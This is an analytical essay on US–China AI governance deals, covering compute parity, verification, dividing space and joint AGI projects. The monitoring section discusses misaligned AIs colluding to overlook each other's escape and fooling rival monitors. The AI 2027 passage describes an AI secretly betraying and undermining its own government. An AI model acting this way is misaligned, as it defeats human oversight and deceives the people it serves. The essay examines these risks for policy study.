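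Kokotajlo has a more general answer for people who fear hidden projects. He argues that if a secret cluster could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, the big companies could get there in a few months with theirs, so the present situation would be even more alarming than he thinks. This is a good reason to prefer some deal to none, but it doesn't make the deal any safer from a hidden project if small clusters turn out to be enough.

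Building more compute protects against secret projects, because the open ones can speed up whenever they need to stay ahead. But it also lets a government that openly breaks the agreement advance much faster. Each government has to decide which it fears more, and this version of the plan assumes that secret cheating is the greater danger.

### Disputes without a referee

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AIs that keep learning while they work. American regulators think this is dangerous because nobody could fully test such an AI before its release, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other over the phone until Xi agrees to ban the method if the United States does too.

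*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that Plan A offers no real procedure for settling disputes. An agreement is supposed to narrow what the parties can fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is meant to produce different results from a plain contest of strength. Plan A explains in detail how each side could wreck the other's economy, but says very little about how they would settle a disagreement before reaching that point. The critic doubts that the gap is accidental, since two parties need a third to break ties and neither would trust one.

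Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure. He argued that openness and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had no clear plan for the rest. The critic answered that leaders might refuse to sign something so vague, because they would be trading an uncertain danger from AI for a definite one, their greatest rival's power to cripple them.

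Both sides already have to agree before the capability ceiling goes up. A similar default rule for new training methods might help, with any disputed method forbidden until both sides approved it. This would favour whichever side wanted to go slower. A determined government could still ignore the rule, but everyone would at least know who had broken it.

Warnings of an intelligence explosion would also be unclear. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, and each side knows the other can detect one. The critic asks how well nuclear deterrence would work if the only sign of an attack were a consensus among experts famous for disagreeing. A leader might then expect the other side to hesitate during a real intelligence explosion but to destroy the data centres for some unrelated reason. China might even gain from destroying both sides' compute if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's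 did.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. He hopes rival companies will act like opposing lawyers, each eager to point out the risks in the other's work. But they would also have a reason to exaggerate those risks.

### What Washington and Beijing would have to accept

The terms look good for China. It is behind, and the deal would bring it close to a tie. It would receive American algorithms, along with everybody else, and more than double its share of world compute. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be much better placed to win than it is now. Even after mutual destruction, it would keep what it had learned about AI and chips, and it already has a stronger industrial base. Davidson considers a Chinese victory a dire outcome because he thinks it would probably leave one dictator in charge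 of the world. He still believes that Plan A lowers the risk of AI taking over by much more than it raises the risk of a Chinese victory.

American officials currently say that their laboratories must keep their lead, so it is hard to see them signing. Alexander acknowledges that the scenario assumes America makes wise decisions, while everyone else has to behave believably. In the scenario, the American president signs because he believes he can't control AI while the race continues.

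China might also refuse. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. A confident, rising country may not feel it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid ruin. Kokotajlo conceded that this would undermine his case for China's interest in a deal, but said that Washington would have more reason to want one if China were catching up. The difficulty is finding a time when both are worried enough to agree. That seems most likely in a close race where neither is sure who leads.

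He has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it approaches China. It could require them to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research and training, which he guesses take about half today. He thinks this might slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He argues that China would gain only a little ground, because so much of its progress comes from copying American work. If he is right, the United States can slow both countries down without an agreement. It can't rely on this for long, because if China caught up, it would have to make its own advances and could do so at full speed.

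Kokotajlo is happy to replace Canada and Mongolia with any other countries willing to host the data centres, and he expects volunteers because the machines would bring money and influence. But a host could also threaten to seize or destroy the machines, which would give it some of the power that the plan was meant to give only to the rival.

### Surveillance

To check that nobody is training a forbidden AI, the inspectors need to see what the chips are doing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that the equipment for this would also let governments read almost anything people ask an AI, in a world where nearly all business and politics would involve AI.

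The plan promises some privacy. AI companies would keep no record of customers' requests on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and a weaker, partly random form of this protection would cover up to 100 million. Up to 100 billion more would have none. The fully private part would be about a millionth of the total and would run less capable AIs. People also couldn't avoid the monitoring by running an advanced model on their own computers, because the plan bans releasing new ones for public download.

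Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under most other plans, where fewer companies and countries would be at the frontier and the public would know less about how they trained their AIs. He added that Plan A would still work fairly well with much more private computing and without the ban on downloadable models. Another commenter thought privacy might become a selling point, since companies could no longer compete by offering smarter AIs.

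These concessions would make the plan's written rules less intrusive, but the critic's main complaint is about enforcement. China has a strong reason to punish the United States for secretly training a more powerful AI. It has no similar reason to punish the United States for reading Americans' messages, and the United States has little reason to protect people in China from their own government. Both governments could drop the privacy rules without changing the balance of power between them.

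### Rival AIs that fight or collude

Separate AIs can watch each other. Plan A relies heavily on this during the 2030s, when AIs from other companies and countries check everything an AI does and report anything suspicious to people. An AI trying to deceive its owners would also have to fool their rivals' AIs.

The safety gained from having AIs monitor one another depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose three AIs monitor a fourth, and each has a 10 per cent chance of missing a plot. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it only once in a thousand times. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that they share a flaw that makes them all miss the plot, it will succeed about 5.1 per cent of the time, some fifty times as often. Open research could make shared flaws more common, because companies that can read each other's methods will tend to build similar AIs.

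The AIs might also cooperate deliberately. A commenter on the LessWrong critique argues that misaligned AIs that held the real power could bargain among themselves and leave humans with nothing. The commenter thinks it is a mistake to hope, as some people do, that at least one would side with humans against the others. For example, an American and a Chinese AI might each agree to overlook the other's escape. Distrust between the two governments would help the AIs if it kept the governments from sharing information.

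Loyal AIs bring the opposite danger, because the two countries' interests would still conflict after the handover in 2040. The AI in charge of each country's weapons could prevent a coup or a reckless order, but if each AI served its own country faithfully, the two could still fight over those interests or, as the Center on Long-Term Risk fears, misjudge each other's threats. Each government would therefore need to trust its rival's AI as well as its own, and whether the rival's AI can be trusted might be much harder to verify than the location of a chip.

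Astral Codex Ten predicts that the AIs will resolve such conflicts through economic bargaining that humans can't understand. That could prevent a war and might even lead the powers to replace their rival AIs with a single one. But if an agreement were too complicated for the owners to follow, they couldn't easily tell whether the AIs had served their countries' interests or their own.

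## Dividing territory, markets and space

A territorial deal is meant to work despite distrust by keeping the powers apart. Each would have its own region, and neither would need to control the other's AI as long as what happened in one region did not affect the other.

### Blocs on Earth

On Earth, a region could be a group of countries that depend on one power's AI. That dependence could give the supplier considerable influence over them without changing any borders.

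The United States and China are both trying to win customers of this kind. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which would have given close allies easy access to advanced American chips, limited sales to most other countries and kept the chips from China. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. In July Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications.

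In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Werbach writes that "American AI" now means AI that runs on chips and models the United States controls. It no longer depends on whether the customer has promised to follow American rules. He quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who described a contest between two "AI stacks" in which America aims to have American models on American hardware do as much of the world's AI work as possible. In December 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips and minerals for AI. India joined in February 2026.

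China's AI+ plan, published in the summer of 2025, describes AI as a new focus of international competition. Abroad, China offers models that anyone can download, along with the training and membership in WAICO described earlier.

These are competing sales campaigns, not agreed spheres. In an agreed division, China might promise not to sell AI in the Gulf in return for an American promise not to sell it in Central Asia. Neither has offered anything like that. Trump even agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. Werbach argues that a government will see today's separate American and Chinese systems as temporary if it expects one side to win the race.

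The blocs also overlap. A company in Indonesia can run a Chinese model on American chips, which puts the same computer in both stacks.

An agreed division of markets could be profitable for both powers and bad for everyone else. Suppose AI services are worth 100 a year to some country, and either power could supply them at a cost of 40. If the two compete, the price may fall close to 40, and the country keeps most of the 60 difference. If they agree that only one of them will supply the country, that power can charge almost 100. Most rich countries prohibit companies from dividing up customers this way, but no court could stop two great powers from doing it.

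### What space is worth

The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. *How to make the future better* argues that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. JordanStone, who writes about space on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks one actor might outgrow the rest of the world this way.

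Suppose AI-run factories in space start with as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and double their capacity every year. They would need about 31 years to use the Sun's whole output. If one power started five years before its rival, it would be 32 times as large for most of that time and could take whatever was left before the rival caught up.

Estimates put the reachable universe at about 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, each with at least 100 billion stars. Anyone who values resources linearly will therefore conclude that almost everything worth dividing is outside the solar system.

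A government might not care about distant galaxies because they are so far away. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large one. If a government valued each year 0.001 per cent less than the year before, a galaxy it could reach in 2.5 million years would be worth about a 70-billionth as much to it as the same galaxy today. Two powers could easily disagree about how much the distant universe matters, which might help them make a deal.

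### What the law allows

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any nation to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies, whether by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or "any other means". The United States, Russia and China are all parties to the treaty, so they couldn't lawfully agree that one would own Mars and another the asteroids.

The treaty is less clear about material that someone has already dug up. A 2015 American law lets citizens own the resources they extract from asteroids, without claiming the asteroids themselves. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States has promoted since 2020, are similar and allow "safety zones" around sites on the Moon. China hasn't signed them and is planning a lunar base with Russia. A power that mined the best sites and told everyone else to keep away could control territory without formally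 claiming it.

Any party can also leave the treaty a year after giving notice. The treaty is a useful starting point for negotiations, but it wouldn't stop a power that was about to become stronger than everyone else.

Governments have more immediate problems in space than dividing up stars. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2026) calls for new international rules on traffic, conflict and care of a shared environment, because satellites, debris and rivalry between countries are all increasing. It also describes a shift in American priorities towards sending people to the Moon and Mars, where questions of control could become practical much sooner than around other stars.

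### Giving galaxies to people

AI 2040's proposal for the galaxies is in a supplement on space governance. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept it out of the main scenario partly because they worried that discussing which kind of auction to use would put off policymakers in Washington.

The supplement would distribute claims to space widely among people, who could trade them for property on Earth. A critique posted on LessWrong, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, describes further rules the proposal considers. The authorities might release 10 per cent of the resources at first, another 10 per cent after a century, another after a millennium, and so on. People might have to wait before selling their claims, and 10 per cent of the resources might go to people who had behaved altruistically.

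If everyone alive today received an equal claim, Americans would hold about 4 per cent of the total and Chinese citizens about 17 per cent. Under the logarithmic model used earlier, the United States would accept 4 per cent only if it put its chance of winning everything below about 65 per cent. A cautious power would therefore accept a surprisingly small share even with fairly good odds, but American leaders who say they are winning would presumably want more. Americans could also buy claims from poorer people, which would move the final division back towards the existing distribution of wealth.

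The critique objects to these sales on the grounds that resources in space may determine how long people can live, because an extremely long life requires a steady supply of usable energy. Someone with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as someone with one. This would undermine the model's assumption that powers care much less about each additional unit of resources, and make compromise harder.

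Trade could also concentrate ownership, as it did after the Russian voucher privatisation. People who expected their present wealth to turn into wealth in space would have strong reason to take risks now and resist safety rules that delayed their gains. The supplement itself warns of a similar scramble if people expect the division to reflect bargaining power.

One remedy in the critique is to forbid people from selling, leasing or borrowing against their shares. Another is to allocate only the space within 1,000 light years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell for future generations to allocate. The first such shell would have seven times the volume of the initial region, so most of the space would remain unallocated. But one commenter pointed out that people might copy themselves to claim more in later rounds. The critique's author suggests treating all of someone's copies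 as one person.

Some writers doubt that these property titles would be worth having. *On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that property rights will survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI and let people exchange company shares for moons and galaxies. A deed to a star would be worthless without someone strong enough to enforce it.

### A deal over the stars in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, includes a very different deal over space. In its "slowdown" ending, American developers delay their most dangerous AI and build a safer one, while China's AI secretly pursues its own goals. The two AIs negotiate, and China's AI agrees to cooperate with the American side in return for a share of the resources in space.

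The governments announce a peace treaty, but China's leaders don't know that their AI has betrayed them. Around 2030 it sabotages their attempts to suppress protests, and they lose power in a bloodless coup. The scenario's other ending has a joint AI, Consensus-1, a shared system of the kind discussed later.

The deal gives distant resources to a party that wants them and takes little from people on Earth in the near future. But it's a poor model for a bargain between the United States and China, because only one of the two states really took part. According to *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, this ending most resembles a story in which the leading country offers its rivals token concessions, uses the extra months to pull ahead, and then shapes the rest of history. A future claim to the stars would be an ideal token concession, since the leader wouldn't hand over anything useful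 until it was too strong for the rival to challenge.

### Letting each side have what it wants most

If two powers value territories differently, a territorial deal can be better for both than an equal split. Suppose each power divides 100 points between the solar system and the distant galaxies, according to how much it values them.

| | Solar system | Distant galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| First power | 80 | 20 |
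| Second power | 30 | 70 |

If the two powers split both the solar system and the galaxies in half, each gets 50 points by its own valuation. The adjusted-winner method, which the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor developed in the 1990s, gives each power more than that. It first gives each item to the power that values it more, so the first power gets the solar system, worth 80 points to it, and the second gets the galaxies, worth 70.

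The first power is now ahead, so it hands over a fraction x of the solar system until both have the same number of points:

80(1 − x) = 70 + 30x.

This gives x = 1/11. The first power keeps ten elevenths of the solar system and the second gets the rest, along with all the galaxies. Each ends up with about 73 points instead of 50.

The method also works for powers of unequal strength. Suppose the first is entitled to 60 per cent and the second to 40. Giving the first power the whole solar system and a fifth of the galaxies gives it 84 points and its rival 56. A 60–40 split of everything would give them 60 and 40.

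All of this assumes that the powers are honest about what they want. Suppose the first power knows its rival's valuations and pretends to value the solar system at only 31 and the galaxies at 69. It still gets the whole solar system, because its rival values it at 30, but it now appears to be far behind, so the method gives it about 28 per cent of the galaxies as compensation. By its true valuation it gets almost 86 points, while its honest rival gets just over 50.

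If both powers try this trick, the result is worse. Suppose the second power also pretends, giving 79 points to the solar system and 21 to the galaxies. The method then gives each power most of what it wants less, and both end up with about 27 points. They would have done much better by splitting everything in half.

The honest solution would also leave the second power vulnerable. Both powers live and make their weapons in the solar system, and every probe to the galaxies would have to start there. The first power would control ten times as much of it as the second, and could use that advantage to cancel the rest of the deal. If the powers insisted on halving the solar system for safety, an equal-points deal would halve the galaxies too, and each power would be back at 50 points. In this example, the powers can't gain from trading unless the second accepts being vulnerable.

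### Whether the borders would hold

Separate regions are safest when defence is easier than attack. Defence may be easier between galaxies, where an invader would have to travel for millions of years and might arrive to find a much larger civilisation. It is much less likely to be easier within the solar system, where satellites pass over every country, spacecraft cross one another's orbits, and a factory near the Sun could block sunlight that another power was using.

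If attackers do have the advantage, a distant ally may be no help. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn about a conquest and prepare a response. They might also prefer to stay out of it. A threat to punish the conqueror so long afterwards is unlikely to deter an attack.

Unequal expansion would cause trouble even before the regions met. If galaxies belonged to whoever reached them first, each side would want to launch ever faster probes. Forethought warns that racing powers might burn much of the available energy to arrive first, although nobody knows how much they could burn this way.

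Agreed borders would reduce the reward for arriving first only if the rightful owner could evict a rival that got there earlier. If one power's probes travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light and the other's at 90 per cent, the faster probes would reach Andromeda about 250,000 years earlier. If the galaxy belonged to the slower power, its probes would arrive to find the other power already well established there.

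Even perfect borders wouldn't contain every danger. Someone in one region might build a weapon that could strike another, or an AI that escaped its makers and spread. Someone might even be able to destroy everything within reach, perhaps by setting off a change in the vacuum of space that spread outwards at the speed of light. Physicists don't know whether this is possible. If it is, and each of a million star systems independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing it, the chance that at least one would do it is about 63 per cent.

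Mass cruelty is different because it might not threaten the neighbours. A ruler could create enormous numbers of minds and make them suffer. The better the region's defences, the harder it would be for outsiders to stop this.

To deal with these dangers, Forethought develops an idea from the AI 2040 supplement. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would stay stronger than anyone in the colony the probe founded. The nightwatchman would enforce a short universal code against seizing others' property, endangering the universe or creating astronomical suffering. It would also stop new probes from leaving without a copy of itself. The colony could otherwise govern itself.

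Under this plan, the territories would remain separate but share one police force. The nightwatchmen would have to monitor large factories and computers everywhere, and a flaw common to all the nightwatchmen would endanger every colony at once. Designing each one differently would avoid this but increase the chance that at least one was faulty. The code might also be too strict or too weak, with nobody able to change it safely. The essay says its authors would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

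The great powers would have to agree on that code before launching anything. A ban on destroying the universe might be relatively easy to negotiate, but a ban on cruelty would be harder because they would have to decide which minds can suffer and what counts as suffering.

### Two divisions of the Earth

Great powers have previously divided places they barely knew. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided the lands Europeans were beginning to explore along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain could claim new lands west of the line, and Portugal could claim those to the east.

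The treaty helped the two avoid a war over the Atlantic. It formally lasted until 1750, partly because both had routes and colonies to protect and more to gain from new conquests than from fighting each other.

The border itself worked badly. Nobody could measure longitude accurately at sea, and the treaty didn't say where the line would run on the far side of the world. Both countries therefore claimed the Moluccas, the islands in present-day Indonesia that were then the source of cloves. In 1529 Spain gave up its claim for 350,000 ducats under a second treaty, which drew a line in the Pacific. Spain later colonised the Philippines, which were on Portugal's side of the new line, while Portuguese settlers moved far into Spain's side of the original line in South America.

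France, England and the Netherlands never accepted the division and built their own empires as they became strong enough. Spain and Portugal also didn't consult the people living in the lands they divided. Millions of them came under foreign rule, and the treaty didn't protect them from either country.

The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907 was closer to a deal between modern great powers. It gave Russia a zone of influence in northern Persia and Britain one in the south-east, with a neutral zone between them. Russia also accepted that Afghanistan lay outside its sphere, and both powers promised not to interfere in Tibet.

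Britain and Russia had been rivals in Asia for most of a century, yet seven years after signing the convention they fought on the same side in the First World War. The convention was part of the reason, but both governments were also worried about Germany, and Russia had just lost a war against Japan when it signed. These conditions made the agreement easier to keep than one between two powers that each hope to win everything.

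The division of Persia went much less smoothly. A British company found oil in the neutral zone in 1908, so one of the most valuable parts of the country had no agreed owner. In 1911 Russian troops moved further into the north, and Russia forced Persia to dismiss Morgan Shuster, the American it had hired to reform its finances. Britain put its relationship with Russia first and did little to help Persia. In 1915 the two powers secretly agreed that Britain would get most of the neutral zone, but the Russian Revolution ended the arrangement two years later.

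The Persian government had no part in negotiating the convention and learned its terms afterwards. The ruler of Afghanistan refused to endorse it, but Britain and Russia went ahead with it anyway. When two great powers agree not to compete over a smaller country, that country can no longer play them off against each other.

Dividing AI markets could do the same to countries that now buy from both sides. Future people would be even less able to object to a division of space. The border problems could also return, since the most valuable resource might turn out to be in a region that neither side wanted at first.

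### Several moral systems or one

The strongest moral reason to divide the future is that nobody knows which values should govern it. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues that under a single autocrat, everyone could have to live by one person's narrow values, with nowhere else to go. With even two systems, people could compare them, and each might have to treat its citizens better to compete.

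Dividing territory doesn't by itself improve the average result. Suppose one of two equally likely moral systems is right, and the value of the future is the share of resources that the right system controls. If one system gets everything, the future is worth either 1 or 0, which averages to 0.5. If each gets half, the future is certain to be worth 0.5, which a cautious person would prefer.

Trade can make the division better than the gamble. One society might care most about preserving wild places and another about ending a practice it considers cruel. If the first gave up the practice and the second left some planets untouched, each could get more of what it valued than it could from its own region alone. This is the same kind of gain as the extra 23 points in the fair-division example.

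Such bargains need a way to check that people are keeping them. In an example from Forethought, someone on Earth agrees to fill some computers with blissful minds if someone in Andromeda runs copies of him. He can't tell from Earth what the computers in Andromeda are running. News of a broken promise would take over two million years to reach him, and he would keep his side of the bargain until then. Nearby regions could trade more safely, because they could inspect each other and stop cooperating sooner.

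The same division makes it more likely that something terrible will happen somewhere. In the two-system example, suppose one of the systems would use its resources to torture people. If a single system ruled, there would be a 50 per cent chance of torture everywhere and a 50 per cent chance of none. An equal split would guarantee torture in half the universe. The expected amount is the same, but if the powers had agreed to leave each other alone, the other power would be bound not to help the victims.

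People may not be able to choose between the two systems. Each ruler could close its borders, and the two might agree to send back anyone who escapes. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because so many of its people were leaving for the West. A ruler with advanced AI could watch everyone much more closely than East Germany did, or have AI teachers raise children who never think of leaving.

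A treaty could include a right to leave. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let most German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, and allowed subjects who disagreed to sell their property and move. The treaty excluded other faiths, and the right to leave was little use to anyone too poor to travel.

A right to leave a region in space would need at least a ship, somewhere to go and someone able to make the ruler let people go. While the regions were close together, neighbours might check through regular visits that people could leave. Once the regions were far apart, only a guard already inside the region could act in time. The powers would have to give that guard authority over their own governments, which is much of what they hoped to avoid by dividing territory.

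## One project owned by several states

In a joint project, several states fund one organisation to build the most advanced AI and share control of it. No member would have to fear falling behind a partner in AI, as long as nobody built advanced AI outside the project.

The members only need to agree beforehand on how to make decisions about the AI, whereas a consensus AI would require them to agree on its goals. Shareholders can similarly disagree about a company's plans and still accept the result of a vote. This arrangement makes a joint project easier to start, but it postpones the hardest arguments until the AI is more powerful and each vote matters more.

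### Forethought's draft treaty

The most concrete proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

It would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making chips. Taiwan is not a founder, to make it easier for China to join. China could buy a stake later, but Forethought presumes Washington would not accept it as a founder.

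Members would need the project's approval to use more than 10^27 computing operations to train any AI. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. It would aim for a lead large enough that it could slow down at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months.

The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15 per cent between them. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy another 23 per cent in stages. The last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that train no frontier AI without permission and don't attack members. Half of this 10 per cent would be divided equally among these countries and half in proportion to population.

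Owners vote in proportion to their shares, except for companies and individuals, who have no votes. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, when to release it, and what limits to place on its goals, such as a rule that it must not be loyal to any one country or person. The founders have 67 per cent between them, so they can narrowly pass a major decision if they all agree. If one refused, the others would almost certainly need votes from outside the group.

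But the United States might not need its partners. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, exactly two thirds. The proposal's summary guards against this by also requiring six of the nine founders to agree to any major decision, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

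Other safeguards are physical. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough chips would still need to run it, and at least six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them.

One way to split the key among the founding states is Shamir's secret sharing. The project chooses a polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and gives each founder a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key. Five points are compatible with every possible key, so five founders together learn nothing about it.

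This would protect a stored model better than one in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of the data centres would be on American soil. The kill switches are supposed to deter the United States from seizing those data centres, but it might never agree to the switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. The United States might accept that more easily, but the threat would be much weaker because the American-owned chips would survive.

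Non-member countries in good standing would get some of the profits, access to the models that the project chose to offer, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude non-members that were not in good standing from trade in AI. If China stayed out but kept its good standing, it would own about 0.9 per cent of the project. A power as cautious as those in the logarithmic model would accept this if it put its own chance of winning a race below about 49 per cent and expected the project to end up with everything and keep paying out. Beijing seems very unlikely to agree to such terms.

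### The satellite precedent

The model for this treaty is Intelsat, which several governments founded in 1964 to own a worldwide network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States was far enough ahead to build the network alone. It wanted partners because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries, and because the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a system that served mainly rich ones.

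Washington kept firm control at first. An American company, COMSAT, both represented the United States and managed the system. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites. The founding text, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61 per cent of the votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

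Fourteen kinds of important decision needed at least 73.5 points of support, 12.5 more than the United States had as the largest member. The other members had only 39 points between them, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States. But the United States also needed at least two allies, because Britain's votes would have brought it only to 69.4.

If members had still not agreed on certain budgets, contracts or launches after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points. Britain's share was a tenth of a point too small to meet this, while Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5. The United States could therefore eventually get these decisions approved without any European votes. The agreement also limited all later members to a combined 17 per cent, which kept the American share above half.

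The United States got these terms partly by promising to renegotiate them, which it did. The second treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), capped each member's voting share at 40 per cent and gradually replaced COMSAT's management with Intelsat's own. Forethought's AGI treaty copies this approach, with permanent terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But five years of AGI might give the United States the means to overpower its partners, which satellites never did.

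Intelsat is also a precedent for cooperation among allies rather than rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a competing system in 1971. The United States withheld the technology most useful for weapons even from its partners. The 1964 agreement had members share inventions from their joint work on satellites, but not inventions related to the launch rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. A general-purpose AI can't be separated as neatly into civilian and military parts.

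The 1971 treaty also exempted separate satellites that a member used only for national security. A similar exemption for AI would allow the kind of secret military project that a deal between great powers has to prevent.

### One laboratory for two rivals

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the United States and China jointly own an AI project. A leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge, and both governments would direct their AI spending to the new lab. It would train a single base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to that country's politics and values. Each country would get roughly half of the compute used to run the models.

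In this hybrid arrangement, the countries develop the AI together but use it separately. They would need to agree on much less than the members of Forethought's project, because neither would need the other's permission to use its own version. But each could use its version against the other.

The argument for the laboratory depends on software being easy to copy. A country can give away a copy of its AI and still have the AI, which isn't true of missiles. If the leader always shared its best model, nobody could get ahead by racing. But the leader might share an inferior model and keep the best one secret. Goldstein and Salib think the joint laboratory could solve this by being the best in the world, because both countries would then know that they had the most advanced AI. They prefer this to disarmament because AI could also cure diseases and create enormous wealth, so countries would lose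 far more by giving it up than by giving up missiles.

Sharing the model might be easier than sharing the chips. Suppose the United States has 80 units of compute and China has 8, as in the estimate of their shares before Plan A. If each put half of its compute into the laboratory and they split the laboratory's compute equally, each would get 22 units. Including the compute each kept at home, the United States would have 62 units and China 26. To be equal, they would have to pool everything and take 44 units each. The United States would then give up 36 units, and it could not easily get back any chips it had moved to China.

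### Who can outvote whom

Neither rival would be likely to join a project the other controlled, so suppose each has 40 per cent of the votes and other states share the remaining 20. The table shows which proposals would pass under three voting rules.

| Who supports the proposal | Votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority | Simple majority, with a veto for each great power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
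| Both great powers | 80% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| One great power and all the other states | 60% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| One great power alone | 40% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Under a simple majority, the other states decide the result whenever the great powers disagree. If they vote together, their 20 per cent gives them as much influence as a great power with 40, because any two of the three can outvote the third. Both powers would have a strong reason to court or bribe them, and each would worry that the other was having more success.

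A two-thirds rule protects both great powers but makes the other states' votes worthless. Nothing can pass unless both powers support it, and if both do, they don't need anyone else. The 1971 Intelsat treaty prevented two large members from running the organisation by themselves. It required two thirds of the votes and the support of at least four governors, who represented members or groups of members.

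A mutual veto at first has the same effect as the two-thirds rule, but it is more durable if the shares change. Suppose the first power pays for an expansion that makes the project 25 per cent larger, and ownership follows investment. The first power will then have 52 per cent of the votes, the second 32, and the other states 16 between them. The first power could win any simple-majority vote alone and reach two thirds with the other states' support, but a written veto would still protect the second power.

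Vetoes also cause deadlock. If two great powers each had a veto and independently supported 80 per cent of proposals, only 64 per cent would pass. A plan that needed five approvals in a row would have about an 11 per cent chance of success. If the other states voted as a bloc with one vote, and were equally likely to agree, a simple majority of the three votes would pass about 90 per cent of proposals. But about 13 per cent of all proposals would pass over a given great power's objection, and one of those might concern the release of a model that it considered a threat to its survival.

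The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when the members disagree. If training continues until they vote to stop it, either power can keep a dangerous project going. Pausing training after each stage until they vote to continue seems safer, since either power can then halt it, but a power with a secret project of its own could use its veto to delay the shared one while it caught up.

Intelsat's 1971 rules made it hard for one member to block proposals alone. A proposal could also pass if all but three governors supported it, however few votes those supporters held. A member with 40 per cent of the votes therefore needed at least three others to block a proposal that everyone else supported. This was acceptable for satellites, but great powers would probably not let smaller states overrule them on AI that could decide their survival.

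### Reasons to cheat or leave

Members of the project have little reason to race each other. Every member benefits from a breakthrough no matter whose researchers make it, so nobody gains by cutting safety precautions to get there first. A member can still gain by taking the results and using them alone.

The simplest way for a member to defect is to copy the model and leave. Under both Intelsat treaties, members could withdraw with three months' notice, provided they paid what they owed. The draft AGI treaty sets no terms for withdrawal. A stricter treaty could make a departing member forfeit its shares and hand over its data centres, but a government leaving to seize a decisive advantage would be unlikely to obey.

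The project could give each founder only an encrypted part of the model, as a reply in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests. This would make copying harder in Forethought's project. It would help little in the Goldstein–Salib laboratory, where both countries must be able to run the model.

A member could gain even more by staying and running a secret project, because that project could start from the laboratory's latest model. A small project working alone would never catch up with the laboratory, under the rule that a tenth of the compute gives a fifth of the speed. But if the laboratory made ten advances in a year, a member's secret project with a tenth of its compute would have all ten plus two of its own. The laboratory would no longer be the best in the world, and the honest member might not know. Joint development would therefore need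 much the same search for hidden chips as a parity deal.

Members may also try to get the benefits without paying. Suppose an extra $100 billion of investment would produce benefits worth $160 billion. If the two powers split the benefits equally no matter who paid, a power that invested alone would get back only $80 billion, so neither would want to do it. Intelsat reduced this problem by tying ownership to investment. If a member declined to pay for costs above the original estimate, others could pay instead and take over part of its share. But in an AI project, the same rule would let the richest member buy more control each time the project expanded.

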